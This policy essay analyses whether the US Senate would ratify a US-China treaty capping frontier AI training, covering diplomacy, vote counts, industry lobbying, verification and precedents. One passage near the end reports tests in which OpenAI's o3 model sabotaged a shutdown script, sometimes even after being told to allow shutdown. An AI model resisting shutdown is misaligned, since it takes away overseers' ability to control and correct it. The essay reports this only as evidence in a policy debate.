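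Trump could probably make the channel binding without Congress if the two governments wanted that. Presidents used executive agreements to set up the hotline with the Soviet Union in 1963 and to agree in 1988 that each country would warn the other before launching long-range missiles. To take on a duty to report accidents inside private AI companies, the government would first need the power to make those companies report to it.

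At the summit, the two sides also promised to finish a memorandum on crisis communication between their militaries as soon as possible. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs, though analysts valued the working groups as a way to keep disputes from escalating.

### The November round

Both governments had promised another exchange by the end of November. In a speech on 10 November, released by the Treasury, Bessent set out what he expected from the dialogue. According to the summary in Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026), the two sides would compare methods for testing advanced models before release, keep human judgment in command and set up a direct line for reporting serious incidents. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)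 linked these plans to the coming meeting in Shenzhen.

Trump and Xi met there on 19 November. In the official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi asked for closer coordination on AI risks and said that AI must always remain under human control. The account does not mention a separate session of the dialogue, shared testing methods or the incident channel. Guangming Online's longer version, under the same title (2026), includes more of Trump's remarks, but its only addition on AI is that he wanted more cooperation on super intelligence, farm products and energy.

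Bessent was more specific the next day, telling the television channel CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither of the Chinese accounts records an agreement about military operations. Udinmwen, in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026), noted that neither government had explained how the agreement would work.

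Joe Biden and Xi set a precedent in November 2024 when they affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Bessent's version covers many more decisions, but it rests on one official's description in an interview. "Involved" could also mean anything from choosing a target to pressing a button, so it would be hard to say what the Senate was consenting to if it voted on that sentence.

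Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department moved to further restrict China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent in data centres abroad. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### The president and his advisers

Trump's officials would block a training ban before it reached the Senate. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, supported the September dialogue but wrote that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", and he rejected what he called a globalist scheme of control. Stan (2026) reports in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the administration has also asked the G20 not to govern AI. An international agency that can halt an American training run would directly contradict this position.

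Bessent leads the talks and is also one of the most vocal advocates of winning the AI race. In September he warned that "nothing else would matter" if China won it (Gonzalez 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*). After Shenzhen he argued that American companies had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Leading the talks is consistent with these views if the administration wants to hear about Chinese accidents without accepting limits on American companies.

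*How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) recommends that the two countries exchange technical practices without negotiating anything like an arms control deal or discussing export controls. Such an exchange would not need a vote in Congress, but it would also leave each government free to ignore what it learned.

For now, the American win-set hardly matters because Trump, the chief negotiator, does not want the kind of agreement that would test it. His term runs until January 2029, and a later president may disagree with him.

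### Senators who want a deal, and senators who want to win

On 23 September 2026, the day before the Washington summit, 17 Democratic senators asked Trump to seek a formal AI agreement with China. IANS's *US senators seek AI safety pact with China* (2026) describes their letter, which Chris Van Hollen of Maryland organised. They wanted common rules for developing, testing and using advanced models, and technical ways to check that both countries followed them. They compared the work to nuclear negotiations with the Soviet Union and asked Trump to consider a mutual pause in development.

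This letter is the clearest support for an AI agreement in the Senate, but its 17 signatories are far short of the 67 votes a treaty needs. About 30 members of the Democratic caucus did not sign, although some may never have seen the letter. The signatories asked for negotiations and did not promise to vote for the result. Signing a letter also carries little political risk for a senator. Byrd and Hagel had about 65 sponsors for their climate resolution, and those sponsors still disagreed about what they would accept.

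In their letter, the senators wanted stronger rules at home without waiting for Beijing, partly because testing before release is voluntary in the United States and partly because they were unsure how consistently China enforces its own requirements. House Democrats led by Sara Jacobs and Ami Bera had sent a similar request for sustained dialogue five days earlier.

Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader, was meanwhile pressing Trump to restrict China's access to American chips and chipmaking equipment. A senator can want both a treaty and chip restrictions. Elizabeth Warren, for example, signed Van Hollen's letter and had earlier joined Republican Jim Banks of Indiana in sponsoring the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers offer their best products to American buyers before selling them to China. But easier access to chips is one of the few things the United States could offer China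 in return for limits on training, and senators in both parties would resist it.

Republican senators have mostly talked about staying ahead of China. In June 2026 Banks expressed concern that China was eroding America's lead. *US is ‘superhero’, China ‘supervillain’ in global AI contest, American officials warn* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026), the article on his website, takes its title from Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee. This is thin evidence about the views of 53 Republican senators. It is consistent with the fact that no Republican signed Van Hollen's letter, though a Democrat organised the letter and may not have sought Republican signatures.

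Republicans are less united against regulation at home. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a budget bill of a provision that would have discouraged states from regulating AI for years. That September Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would require companies that train models with more than 10^26 operations to submit them to an Energy Department testing programme before release, or pay at least $1 million a day.

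The Hawley-Blumenthal bill could become part of the law implementing an international agreement on testing, since it would give the government access to models and a way to punish companies that refuse. It would not be enough for a training ban, because it covers only models trained with at least 100 times the computing power the draft treaty would allow, and it would supervise those models rather than forbid them. Passing such a bill before any treaty existed would also help a later treaty, as the 2020 law on refrigerants helped the Kigali Amendment, because companies would already have paid most of the cost of complying.

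A new Congress begins on 3 January 2027, when the senators elected in November 2026 take their seats. Sponsors of pending bills will have to reintroduce them. Neither party will have close to the 67 votes needed to approve a treaty. The Democratic caucus in the outgoing Senate has 47 members, so a treaty that all of them supported would still need 20 Republicans, and a law would need 13 to end debate. Each seat the Democrats gain lowers both numbers by one, so even a caucus of 53 would need 14 Republicans for a treaty.

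That arithmetic assumes Democrats would vote together, which is optimistic. Workers who build data centres belong to unions that Democrats rely on, and some of the states with the most to lose from a training ban, above all California, elect Democrats. Climate policy similarly divided Democrats according to what their states produced.

### Companies, their employees and the public

AI companies have sometimes asked for international control. In May 2023 three leaders of OpenAI, including its chief executive Sam Altman, wrote that the world would probably need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency for superintelligence. They described an authority that could inspect systems above a certain level of computing power or ability and require audits of them. But that authority would supervise companies like theirs, whereas the draft treaty would stop those companies from training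 new frontier models.

In 2025 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz helped launch Leading the Future, a campaign fund with more than $100 million to oppose candidates who favour strict AI rules. Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI that favours more regulation, gave $20 million to a group on the other side in February 2026. Both funds concentrate on domestic rules, so we can't infer from their spending how the industry would lobby on a treaty, but it does show that a senator voting on one could expect well-funded allies and opponents.

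Chip companies have simpler interests. A cap on training would shrink the market for the most expensive chips, and monitoring would add costs to those they still sold. Nvidia, which dominates that market, campaigned against the GAIN AI Act to defend some of its sales to China. The Senate attached the act to its annual defence bill in October 2025, but the final version left it out. Nvidia would have far more reason to fight a treaty that threatened its main business.

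It is hard to find a large company that would gain from a worldwide limit on AI, as DuPont did from the limit on CFCs. DuPont could sell substitutes, but an AI company held to small models would have no comparable product to sell in place of larger ones. Firms that make specialised or safety-testing systems might benefit. A weaker agreement on testing looks better for the leading American companies if it burdens Chinese competitors equally.

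Employees have been more willing than their companies to ask for binding limits. In September 2025, the Global Call for AI Red Lines urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on prohibited uses and behaviours of AI, with robust enforcement. Its signatories included OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba and staff from Anthropic and Google DeepMind. As of early December 2026, governments had reached no such agreement. Employees have no vote on a treaty, but senators listened carefully to the directors of the weapons laboratories in 1999, and the people who build AI systems could similarly influence whether testing and verification seem credible.

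Americans tend to like the idea of international limits on AI in polls. In a 2024 survey by the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation, large majorities of both Republicans and Democrats supported an international agency to regulate large AI projects and a treaty against weapons that kill without human control. Respondents received a short briefing and arguments from both sides before answering, so their answers were more considered than a snap reaction. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, published a poll in which 64 percent of American adults said superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe, or should never be developed.

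These surveys are weak evidence of how a ratification fight would go. Respondents did not have to weigh a ban against a fall in their pension funds, or judge a claim that China was cheating. A small group that expects to lose can also outweigh a large one that mildly approves. Ranchers, for example, stopped the biodiversity convention with telephone calls when few Americans could have described it.

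### China: approval is easy once the leadership decides

In China, the party leadership would decide whether to accept an agreement, and the legislature's Standing Committee would follow its decision. Xi has said publicly that AI must stay under human control, which makes it easier for officials to work on safety. But his government is also promoting wide use of AI, and in August 2025 the State Council set a goal of more than 70 percent adoption of AI devices and software agents by 2027. A cap on training would let companies keep using existing models, but it would limit the development of the better ones that the plan presumably counts on.

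China's ministries have different stakes in an agreement. The Cyberspace Administration already assesses and registers public AI services, mainly to control content and protect security, and an agreement on testing could add to its responsibilities. The industry ministry and the state planners exist to promote growth. The foreign ministry has supported a larger international role, and in July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, to be based in Shanghai. China might therefore accept an international agency more readily than the present American administration would, though probably one that helps developing countries get access to AI and leaves Chinese data centres alone. It would be much harder to persuade China to give inspectors a right to visit those centres, especially where the army uses them.

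Chinese nationalist opinion is not a major obstacle at the moment. Asia Times (2026) reported that Chinese state media and commentators attributed the September talks to American fear of falling behind, and cited the AI partnerships China had formed with 28 countries in July. An audience that believes Washington is asking for talks out of weakness will readily accept a dialogue, but it may be less willing to accept a treaty that preserves the American lead.

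Local governments and companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek cannot veto a treaty, but a ban would depend on their cooperation. Cities have subsidised data centres and given companies vouchers for computing time, so local officials would have to police businesses they have paid to attract. The Montreal Protocol ran into this problem. China had agreed to stop producing the ozone-destroying gas CFC-11 by 2010, but scientists later traced a rise in emissions after 2012 largely to the eastern provinces of Shandong and Hebei. The central government tightened enforcement and emissions fell. Monitoring stations in Korea and Japan could detect the gas, but an AI training run emits nothing comparable.

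### The European Union: two kinds of permission

The EU could implement a moderate agreement through its existing AI Act, which presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a systemic risk. The developer of such a model must notify the European Commission, test the model and report serious incidents. A treaty on testing and incident reports would mostly extend these rules to other countries, as the Montreal Protocol did for American rules on CFCs.

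A ban on training large models would be harder for the EU to approve, because the AI Act does not prohibit them and the Council and the European Parliament would have to change it. The act also excludes military and national security uses, because the EU's treaties leave national security to the member states. If an agreement covered those uses, the EU and each of its 27 members would probably have to ratify it.

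Several governments would have reasons to hesitate. In November 2023, as the EU was finishing the AI Act, France, Germany and Italy jointly resisted binding rules for the most general models. France in particular wanted to protect Mistral, its leading AI company. In July 2025 the heads of dozens of European companies, including Mistral and Airbus, asked for a two-year pause in applying parts of the act. Dutch approval would matter because the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, so any system for tracking chips would work better with the Dutch government's help.

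### The treaty that already exists

Governments have negotiated one binding treaty on AI, and it is much milder than the proposals above. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature on 5 September 2024. The United States, Britain, Israel, Norway and the EU were among those that signed on the first day. Canada, Japan and others signed later. China took no part in the negotiations.

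Members must assess the risks that AI systems pose to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and give people a way to complain when a system harms their rights. The convention does not limit the size of the models anyone may train, and it does not cover national defence. Members need not apply it to activities that protect their national security, and it mostly leaves out research and development on systems not yet in use. Each member also chooses whether to apply the convention's rules directly to private companies or address their risks through other measures. American negotiators had pressed for this flexibility, which lets a government join without passing a sweeping new law.

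The Council of Europe's AI convention takes effect about three months after five signatories ratify it, including at least three Council members. The EU signed for its 27 members but is not itself a Council member, so its ratification would count toward the five but not the three. This threshold is very low, but the convention had not met it by the end of 2025, more than a year after it opened for signature. The delay is probably due more to governments being in no hurry to change anything than to hostile legislatures.

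The Biden administration signed the convention four months before leaving office but did not send it to the Senate, which has never voted on an AI treaty. Trump's officials have shown no interest in submitting it. The convention's conference of members is the kind of international body Kratsios has warned against, even though it cannot give orders to companies.

The Council of Europe's AI convention can take effect without the United States, because it needs ratification by only five signatories, at least three of them Council members. A training ban with the same rule could take effect just as easily, but it might then bind Norway and Switzerland while companies in California and Hangzhou continued training.

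## What the test ban and Kyoto do and do not show about AI

A treaty that bound only Norway and Switzerland would not restrain the leading AI companies. The history of the test ban and Kyoto suggests that one binding the United States would not get through the Senate. A pessimist could set out the argument in four steps:

1. An effective agreement must bind both the United States and China.
2. Binding the United States for long takes two thirds of the Senate, or a law passed by both houses.
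3. The costs fall on well-organised companies and particular states, so at least 34 senators will oppose it.
4. The agreement will therefore fail, or its supporters will weaken it until it no longer works.

The argument is strongest against a worldwide cap on AI training. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty banning training runs of more than 10^24 operations. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt progress towards superintelligence, and they accept that the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist.

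### Must an agreement bind both countries?

Kyoto could do some good without the United States, because every tonne of carbon dioxide that Europe avoided emitting still helped. A cap on training the most capable AI models would achieve much less if one leading developer stayed outside it. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, puts American models about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries paused but nobody enforced the limit elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years.

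Other agreements need fewer members. Governments that warn one another about AI accidents, or share ways of testing models, benefit even if China stays out.

The pessimist can reply that even if China ratified a treaty, it might not bind Chinese companies. *Local detours on a narrow path*, an essay on how an AI treaty could fail inside China, describes regulators who enforce the rules in campaigns, selectively and unevenly, when the party or the state wants results. The essay does not treat this as a fatal flaw, since regulators can be competent and open to scrutiny without being independent, but American senators may be less willing to accept it.

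### Does binding the United States take the Senate or a law?

Presidents already have some power over AI, including export controls on chips. Scher and colleagues point to several other powers that could help restrict research. Under export law, a company needs the same licence to share controlled technology with a foreign citizen inside the United States as it does to ship the technology abroad. The government used its rules on arms exports to restrict private encryption software until 1996. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, officials can forbid a patent applicant to publish or even use the invention.

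A president could promise China in an executive agreement to use these powers in a particular way. The promise might last only as long as the presidency, but AI changes quickly enough that even a four-year promise could be useful.

The pessimist answers that these powers mostly control who may receive a technology, while a cap would have to control what American companies do with their own computers. Secrecy orders apply to patent applications, and training a model doesn't require a patent. China has also seen the United States leave the Paris Agreement twice and abandon the Iran deal. It is unlikely to open its data centres to inspectors in return for a promise that the next president could cancel.

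Scher and colleagues want a halt that could last decades, and a president would need Congress for that. A pause of two or three years is different because one president could negotiate it and still be in office when it ended, though the president would still need legal authority to make companies comply.

### Would a third of the Senate block it?

After the last race, the Democratic caucus is set to have 56 seats in the Senate that meets in January 2027 (Altimari and Lesniewski, 2026, *Mary Peltola unseats Republican Sen. Dan Sullivan in Alaska*), including two senators who caucus with the party (Hanson, 2026, *Mary Peltola wins Alaska Senate election in final Democratic flip*). If all 56 supported an AI agreement and every senator voted, it would need 11 Republican votes to pass as a treaty, or four to end debate on it as a law.

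Suppose a president submits a treaty with China that caps new training runs and lets inspectors into data centres. The numbers in this example are invented, except for the sizes of the two parties.

| Group | Senators |
|---|---|
| Likely supporters (46 Democrats and 4 Republicans) | 50 |
| Democrats worried about jobs and tax revenue in their states | 10 |
| Republicans who fear advanced AI but doubt that China would comply | 12 |
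| Firm opponents, all Republicans | 28 |

With 50 likely supporters, the president needs 17 of the 22 undecided senators, while the opposition needs only 6 of them to reach 34. If the president wins all ten undecided Democrats, he or she still needs seven of the twelve Republicans who doubt China, so the pivotal senator is the seventh easiest of those twelve to persuade.

Side payments, such as federal money for research centres or power lines in states that would lose data-centre construction, might win eight of the Democrats. To win over doubtful Republicans, the Senate could attach conditions that require warrants for inspections and a vote in Congress before anyone tightens the cap. Suppose these conditions win seven Republicans but lose two original supporters, who now think the treaty too weak. A president with a hawkish reputation might win four more of the doubtful Republicans and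 four of the firm opponents.

| What the president offers | Undecided Democrats won | Doubtful Republicans won | Firm opponents won | Supporters lost | Votes for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Side payments | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 58 |
| Side payments and conditions | 8 | 7 | 0 | 2 | 63 |
| The same, from a hawkish president | 8 | 11 | 4 | 2 | 71 |

A less hawkish president who offers both side payments and conditions gets 63 votes, four short of two-thirds of the full Senate. The treaty would pass with those 63 only if at least six of its opponents stayed away. The same 63 senators could end debate on a bill with three votes to spare, although the House would have to pass it too.

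Whether a treaty passes depends most on how many senators firmly oppose it. A skilful president has a chance against 28 firm opponents, but 34 can block the treaty whatever bargain the president strikes with the other senators. Anyone who argues that the Senate would block an AI treaty therefore has to show that at least 34 senators would refuse any terms the president could offer, and an industry's opposition does not establish that. The chemical weapons treaty also had serious critics, and it passed with 29 Republican votes.

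Two of the usual ways to win votes are harder to use for AI. Obama could offer Republicans $85 billion for the nuclear weapons complex because New START didn't limit that spending. The obvious offers to a senator who worries about China are more money for military AI and stricter controls on chip exports. But the money could pay for the large training runs that the treaty forbids, and China would probably demand easier access to chips in return for signing.

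A hawkish president also has to want a treaty. Common Dreams' *Sanders Urges 'Great Deal Maker' Trump to Forge 'Comprehensive' AI Treaty* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders urged Trump, as a "great deal maker", to negotiate an AI treaty with Xi, and compared it to the nuclear agreement between Reagan and Gorbachev. But Trump had recently told the United Nations that he rejected limits on AI development, according to Enikos' *Politico* (2026), a Greek summary of a Politico story.

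### Could party politics or an accident change the count?

Opinion on AI does not yet follow party lines as closely as opinion on climate or arms control. Polls find support for limits among voters of both parties, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 against discouraging state regulation of AI. This could change once a president signs an agreement. The Byrd-Hagel resolution also drew its 95 votes from both parties, but Clinton could learn little from the vote about what senators would accept.

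A serious accident could matter more, because it would make the no-agreement outcome look worse. In October 1962 the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and John F. Kennedy reportedly put the chance of war at one in three or higher. The following August, the two countries and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests everywhere except underground, and the Senate approved it seven weeks later by 80 votes to 19. The crisis was one reason the treaty succeeded. Others were public fear of radioactive fallout and the fact that the weapons laboratories could keep testing underground. Finke argues more generally that fear of nuclear war led governments to accept international inspections they might otherwise have found too costly or intrusive.

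But an accident could push senators either towards an agreement or away from one. The 17 Democrats who asked Trump in September 2026 to negotiate with China gave recent "safety incidents" as a reason in their letter, which the Senate Commerce Committee published as *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*. In November 2025 the AI company Anthropic disclosed that Chinese state-sponsored hackers had used its coding tool against about thirty targets. The tool did 80 to 90 percent of the work, and roughly four of the intrusions succeeded. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, cite this as a reason not to trust China's proposals for governing AI. An accident at an American company might win votes for a treaty, while an attack from China could stop ratification, as the invasion of Afghanistan did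 for SALT II.

### If the vote fails, does the restraint fail too?

A country can continue to restrain itself after the Senate rejects a treaty. The United States has not tested a nuclear weapon since 1992, and it observed the main limits of SALT II for years without ratifying it. If the United States and China had already stopped the largest training runs before a Senate vote, they could maintain the halt even if the treaty were rejected, each on condition that the other did the same.

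Kyoto may be a closer precedent for AI than the test ban. Nobody was making money from nuclear tests, and the American government ran the laboratories that would have carried them out. AI companies would have investors and customers waiting for the next model, and the government would need legal authority to stop the companies. The United States neither ratified Kyoto nor met its target, and American emissions from 2008 to 2012 were still above the 1990 level.

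Senators are more likely to weaken a treaty than to defeat it, but weakening it would also do less damage. The Senate attached 28 conditions to the Chemical Weapons Convention, and the United States still destroyed the last of its declared chemical weapons in July 2023. Some conditions would do more harm to an AI treaty. If senators exempted military data centres, for instance, the largest training runs could move there.

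### How AI differs from warheads and carbon dioxide

The test ban raised fears of cheating but cost American companies almost nothing. Kyoto could have cost many companies a lot of money, but a country would have found it hard to hide its power stations. A cap on AI training would have both problems, because private companies would lose money and rivals might train models in secret.

An AI agreement would also affect a very valuable industry. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on the draft treaty, Scher (2025) put the market for CFCs around the time of the Montreal Protocol at about $10 billion and the stock-market value of Nvidia alone at $4 trillion. Because the first figure is annual sales and the second is a company's share value, the gap is smaller than they suggest, but it is still very large. Scher also noted that a more powerful AI system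 is both more useful and more dangerous. This makes it harder to ban the risky models and keep the profitable ones than it was to ban CFCs and keep refrigerators.

Inspection would be harder for AI than for chemical weapons. An inspector can test a sample for nerve agent, but the same chips can serve customers at one time and train a forbidden model at another. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes several partial remedies, including cameras in data centres, records from equipment suppliers, infrared satellite images and checks of building plans for hidden rooms. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes adapting the chemical weapons system, adding usage logs from cloud companies to audits and surprise inspections.

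AI companies would worry about what else inspectors might see, since the building that holds the chips may also hold the finished model and the methods used to train it. In 2001 George W. Bush's administration rejected a draft inspection system for the Biological Weapons Convention partly because it could expose companies' secrets. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends building AI data centres apart from other data centres and from sensitive military sites, so that inspectors see less unrelated material. This would help only with new data centres.

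The draft treaty would give inspectors access to a suspected site within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year in each country. American courts would probably have to issue warrants within a day. Each inspection would need the consensus of an executive council whose first members are the United States and China, so either country could veto inspections of its own sites. That veto would appeal to senators who worry about sovereignty but not to those who expect China to cheat.

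Some differences make AI easier to control. Scher estimates that about three factories make the central component of nearly all advanced AI chips, so inspectors could count new chips as they leave. Large data centres are also hard to hide, because a single high-end chip uses about as much electricity as a home. Small groups of chips are easier to hide. The draft treaty would require monitoring for anything larger than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a set that cost about $500,000 in 2025.

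A government's own interest might also favour restraint. Nuclear weapons give the country that builds them an advantage over its rivals, but Scher argues that a superintelligence nobody can control would be as dangerous to its makers as to everyone else, so a government that believed this would gain nothing by cheating. The argument depends on that belief, and most of the senators who would have to vote on a treaty have not said they share it.

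### What happens while the Senate waits

A cap on the computing used to train AI would weaken during a long delay in ratification, while a cap on warheads would not. Scher and colleagues cite research finding that the computing needed to reach a given level of AI ability falls to about a third of its previous level each year as methods improve. If that continued, the computing needed would fall by a factor of 3^*t* over a delay of *t* years. The table applies this rate to the time the Senate took to decide on earlier agreements.

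| Agreement | Time from signature or adoption to Senate vote | Reduction in computing needed for the same ability |
|---|---|---|
| Limited test ban, 1963 | 7 weeks | 1.2 times |
| INF Treaty | 6 months | 1.7 times |
| New START | 8 months | 2 times |
| Comprehensive test ban | 3 years | about 28 times |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 4 years 3 months | about 110 times |
| Kigali Amendment | 5 years 11 months | about 670 times |

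If the delay between signing and a ratification vote were as long as it was for the test ban, a limit of 10^24 operations would by then allow models that would have needed about 28 times as much computing when the president signed. To keep the models allowed under the treaty no more capable than at signing, negotiators would have to lower the limit to less than 4 × 10^22. The draft treaty also restricts research into better methods, but companies could continue that research until the treaty took effect.

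Delay would also make the research limits harder to check. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have around 5,000 researchers, few enough for inspectors to interview many of them. Scher points out that if AI systems come to do most of the research, inspectors will have to find out what those systems are working on.

Governments can shorten the gap by applying a treaty provisionally before it enters into force, which the Vienna Convention allows. A president could do this as far as existing American law permits. Governments could also announce a freeze when they sign. Without such a step, a signatory's only duty would be to avoid defeating the treaty's purpose, and it is doubtful that this duty would stop a private company from training a model.

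### The argument that the Senate should say no

Some critics would oppose an AI safety treaty even if it had 67 votes in the Senate. In *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*, McBride and Thierer (2025) argue that people within a single country cannot agree on what a safe or well-behaved model is, so governments with opposed values are unlikely to. They also fear that limits on what models can do would become limits on speech. Companies have refused to give government safety institutes early access to their models, and McBride and Thierer think companies are highly unlikely to open their code and data to foreign inspectors. They welcome dialogue but think it would be foolish for the United States "to tie its own hands" while authoritarian governments ignore their promises.

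Dodge and Hochberg go further and argue that China wants AI arms control because American courts would enforce an agreement against American companies, while the Communist Party would protect Chinese companies from it. They add that China is behind, so it gains if everyone else slows down. They would rather the United States and its allies deny China advanced chips, chipmaking machines and skilled people, and they cite estimates that the West's control over these could last another five to ten years.

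The objection about values has little force against a cap on computing or a duty to report accidents, because governments can agree on those without agreeing on what a model should output. As for speech, American courts would not let a treaty override the First Amendment, though they might therefore strike down the research limits.

Cheating is a more serious problem. The 1972 convention banning biological weapons had no inspections, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret biological weapons programme after joining it. But the Soviet Union also destroyed the missiles that the INF Treaty banned, with American inspectors in the country. Those inspections ended in 2001, and the violation that led the United States to withdraw came later. This record suggests that inspections matter more than a government's character, and it supports the critics only if nobody can inspect AI.

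Dodge and Hochberg say that inspectors cannot usefully count chip time, model files or engineers, but their own policy depends on knowing where the chips go. They describe how smugglers allegedly sent restricted chips through Singapore and how Chinese organisations sought access to others through cloud services. Their position is consistent, because imperfect tracking can still slow China down, whereas a treaty would need to catch almost every large violation. Better chip tracking would still help both their policy and a treaty.

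The main disagreement is about which danger is worse. If a Chinese lead is worse, a cap that lets China catch up is a bad deal, and Scher and colleagues concede that their treaty would give up the American lead. If the worse danger is that any developer could lose control of its system, being ahead offers no protection, and denying chips to China would not fix a problem in an American model. Dodge and Hochberg themselves cite tests in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown script in 79 of 100 runs, and in 7 of 100 even after researchers told it to allow the shutdown.

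A senator can reasonably hold either view, so some of the opposition to an AI treaty would come from conviction, as it did with the test ban in 1999, and side payments would not remove it.

### Designing an agreement that could pass

Negotiators could start with a framework, a general agreement that sets up meetings and procedures and leaves the limits for later. Scher and colleagues suggest a similar sequence, in which the United States and China would first make joint declarations, such as a promise not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on power grids or hospitals. They would then set up secure channels, exchange confidential reports and warn each other before large training runs. They would negotiate a cap only after these steps. The early steps need little or nothing from Congress, and they would give officials practice in checking each other's claims.

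The main drawback of starting with a framework agreement is delay, and the framework may also set terms that later prove unacceptable. The 1985 ozone convention led to the Montreal Protocol about two and a half years later. The 1992 climate convention led to the Berlin terms, which exempted developing countries and so led the Senate to oppose Kyoto. The Harvard International Review's *Envisioning an AI Paris Agreement* discusses modeling an AI agreement on the Paris Agreement. Letting countries set their own targets attracted more of them to Paris but also let them promise little. In an AI agreement, the countries with the most advanced models could be the ones that promise least.

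A narrow agreement gives opponents less to attack. The 1963 treaty did not ban underground tests and passed easily, but the United States then carried out most of its roughly 1,000 nuclear tests underground. The understanding that Bessent described in November 2026, on keeping a human involved in major military operations, is similarly narrow. As Reuters reported it, the understanding would not restrict what any company may train.

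The entry-into-force rule determines how many governments can keep the treaty from taking effect. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) presents the draft as an agreement between the United States and China that other countries would join later. If each country had an independent 95 percent chance of ratifying, there would be about a 90 percent chance that both would ratify, compared with about 10 percent for all 44 countries that the test ban needs. Starting with two also prevents a third country from demanding concessions in exchange for its ratification, as Russia did with Kyoto. But companies might move to countries outside the agreement, and other governments may resent rules that two powers wrote for them.

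Presidents have sometimes put senators on the negotiating team. William McKinley sent three to negotiate peace with Spain in 1898, and the Senate approved the treaty by 57 votes to 27, one more than it needed. Woodrow Wilson took none to Paris in 1919. Two leading senators, the Democrat Tom Connally and the Republican Arthur Vandenberg, helped negotiate the United Nations Charter, which passed by 89 to 2 in 1945. Senators who take part can warn the president early about terms that will not pass, and they stake some of their own reputation on the result. They also learn how far the president is willing to go, and can use this against him. A senator who attends the talks may still oppose the agreement, as Chuck Hagel did after going to Kyoto as an observer.

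Congress could also regulate AI at home first. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes domestic rules that begin with risk assessments before large training runs and later add audits of data centres, alongside an international agency and an agreement on chips. According to MIRI's *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, members of both houses have asked what legislation would help. MIRI distinguishes laws that could pass sooner and serve as intermediate steps from more difficult laws that would address the main danger.

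A domestic law would settle much of the fight over costs in advance, as one did for the Kigali Amendment. But it would give away something American negotiators could have traded, and critics would say that only American companies were following the limits. Congress could reduce both problems by writing a law whose strictest limits take effect only once China has adopted matching ones.

Senators may care as much about how long an AI agreement lasts as about what it limits, since many disliked the test ban's unlimited duration. Finke recommends a fixed period, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for safely relaxing the limits. A country could leave earlier in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. The fastest construction of a leading data centre has taken about that long, so members would have time to respond if an outsider began to catch up. A fixed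 end date makes the treaty easier to accept, but companies could spend the last year preparing to race.

The MIRI draft has no end date, and a country must give 12 months' notice to withdraw. Before leaving, it must also hand over or disable its large clusters of AI chips. If it later tries to build superintelligence, the remaining members may respond with sanctions, sabotage or military strikes. These rules are meant to stop a country from leaving in order to race ahead. To approve the treaty, two thirds of the Senate would have to accept that the United States could not withdraw and keep its AI industry.
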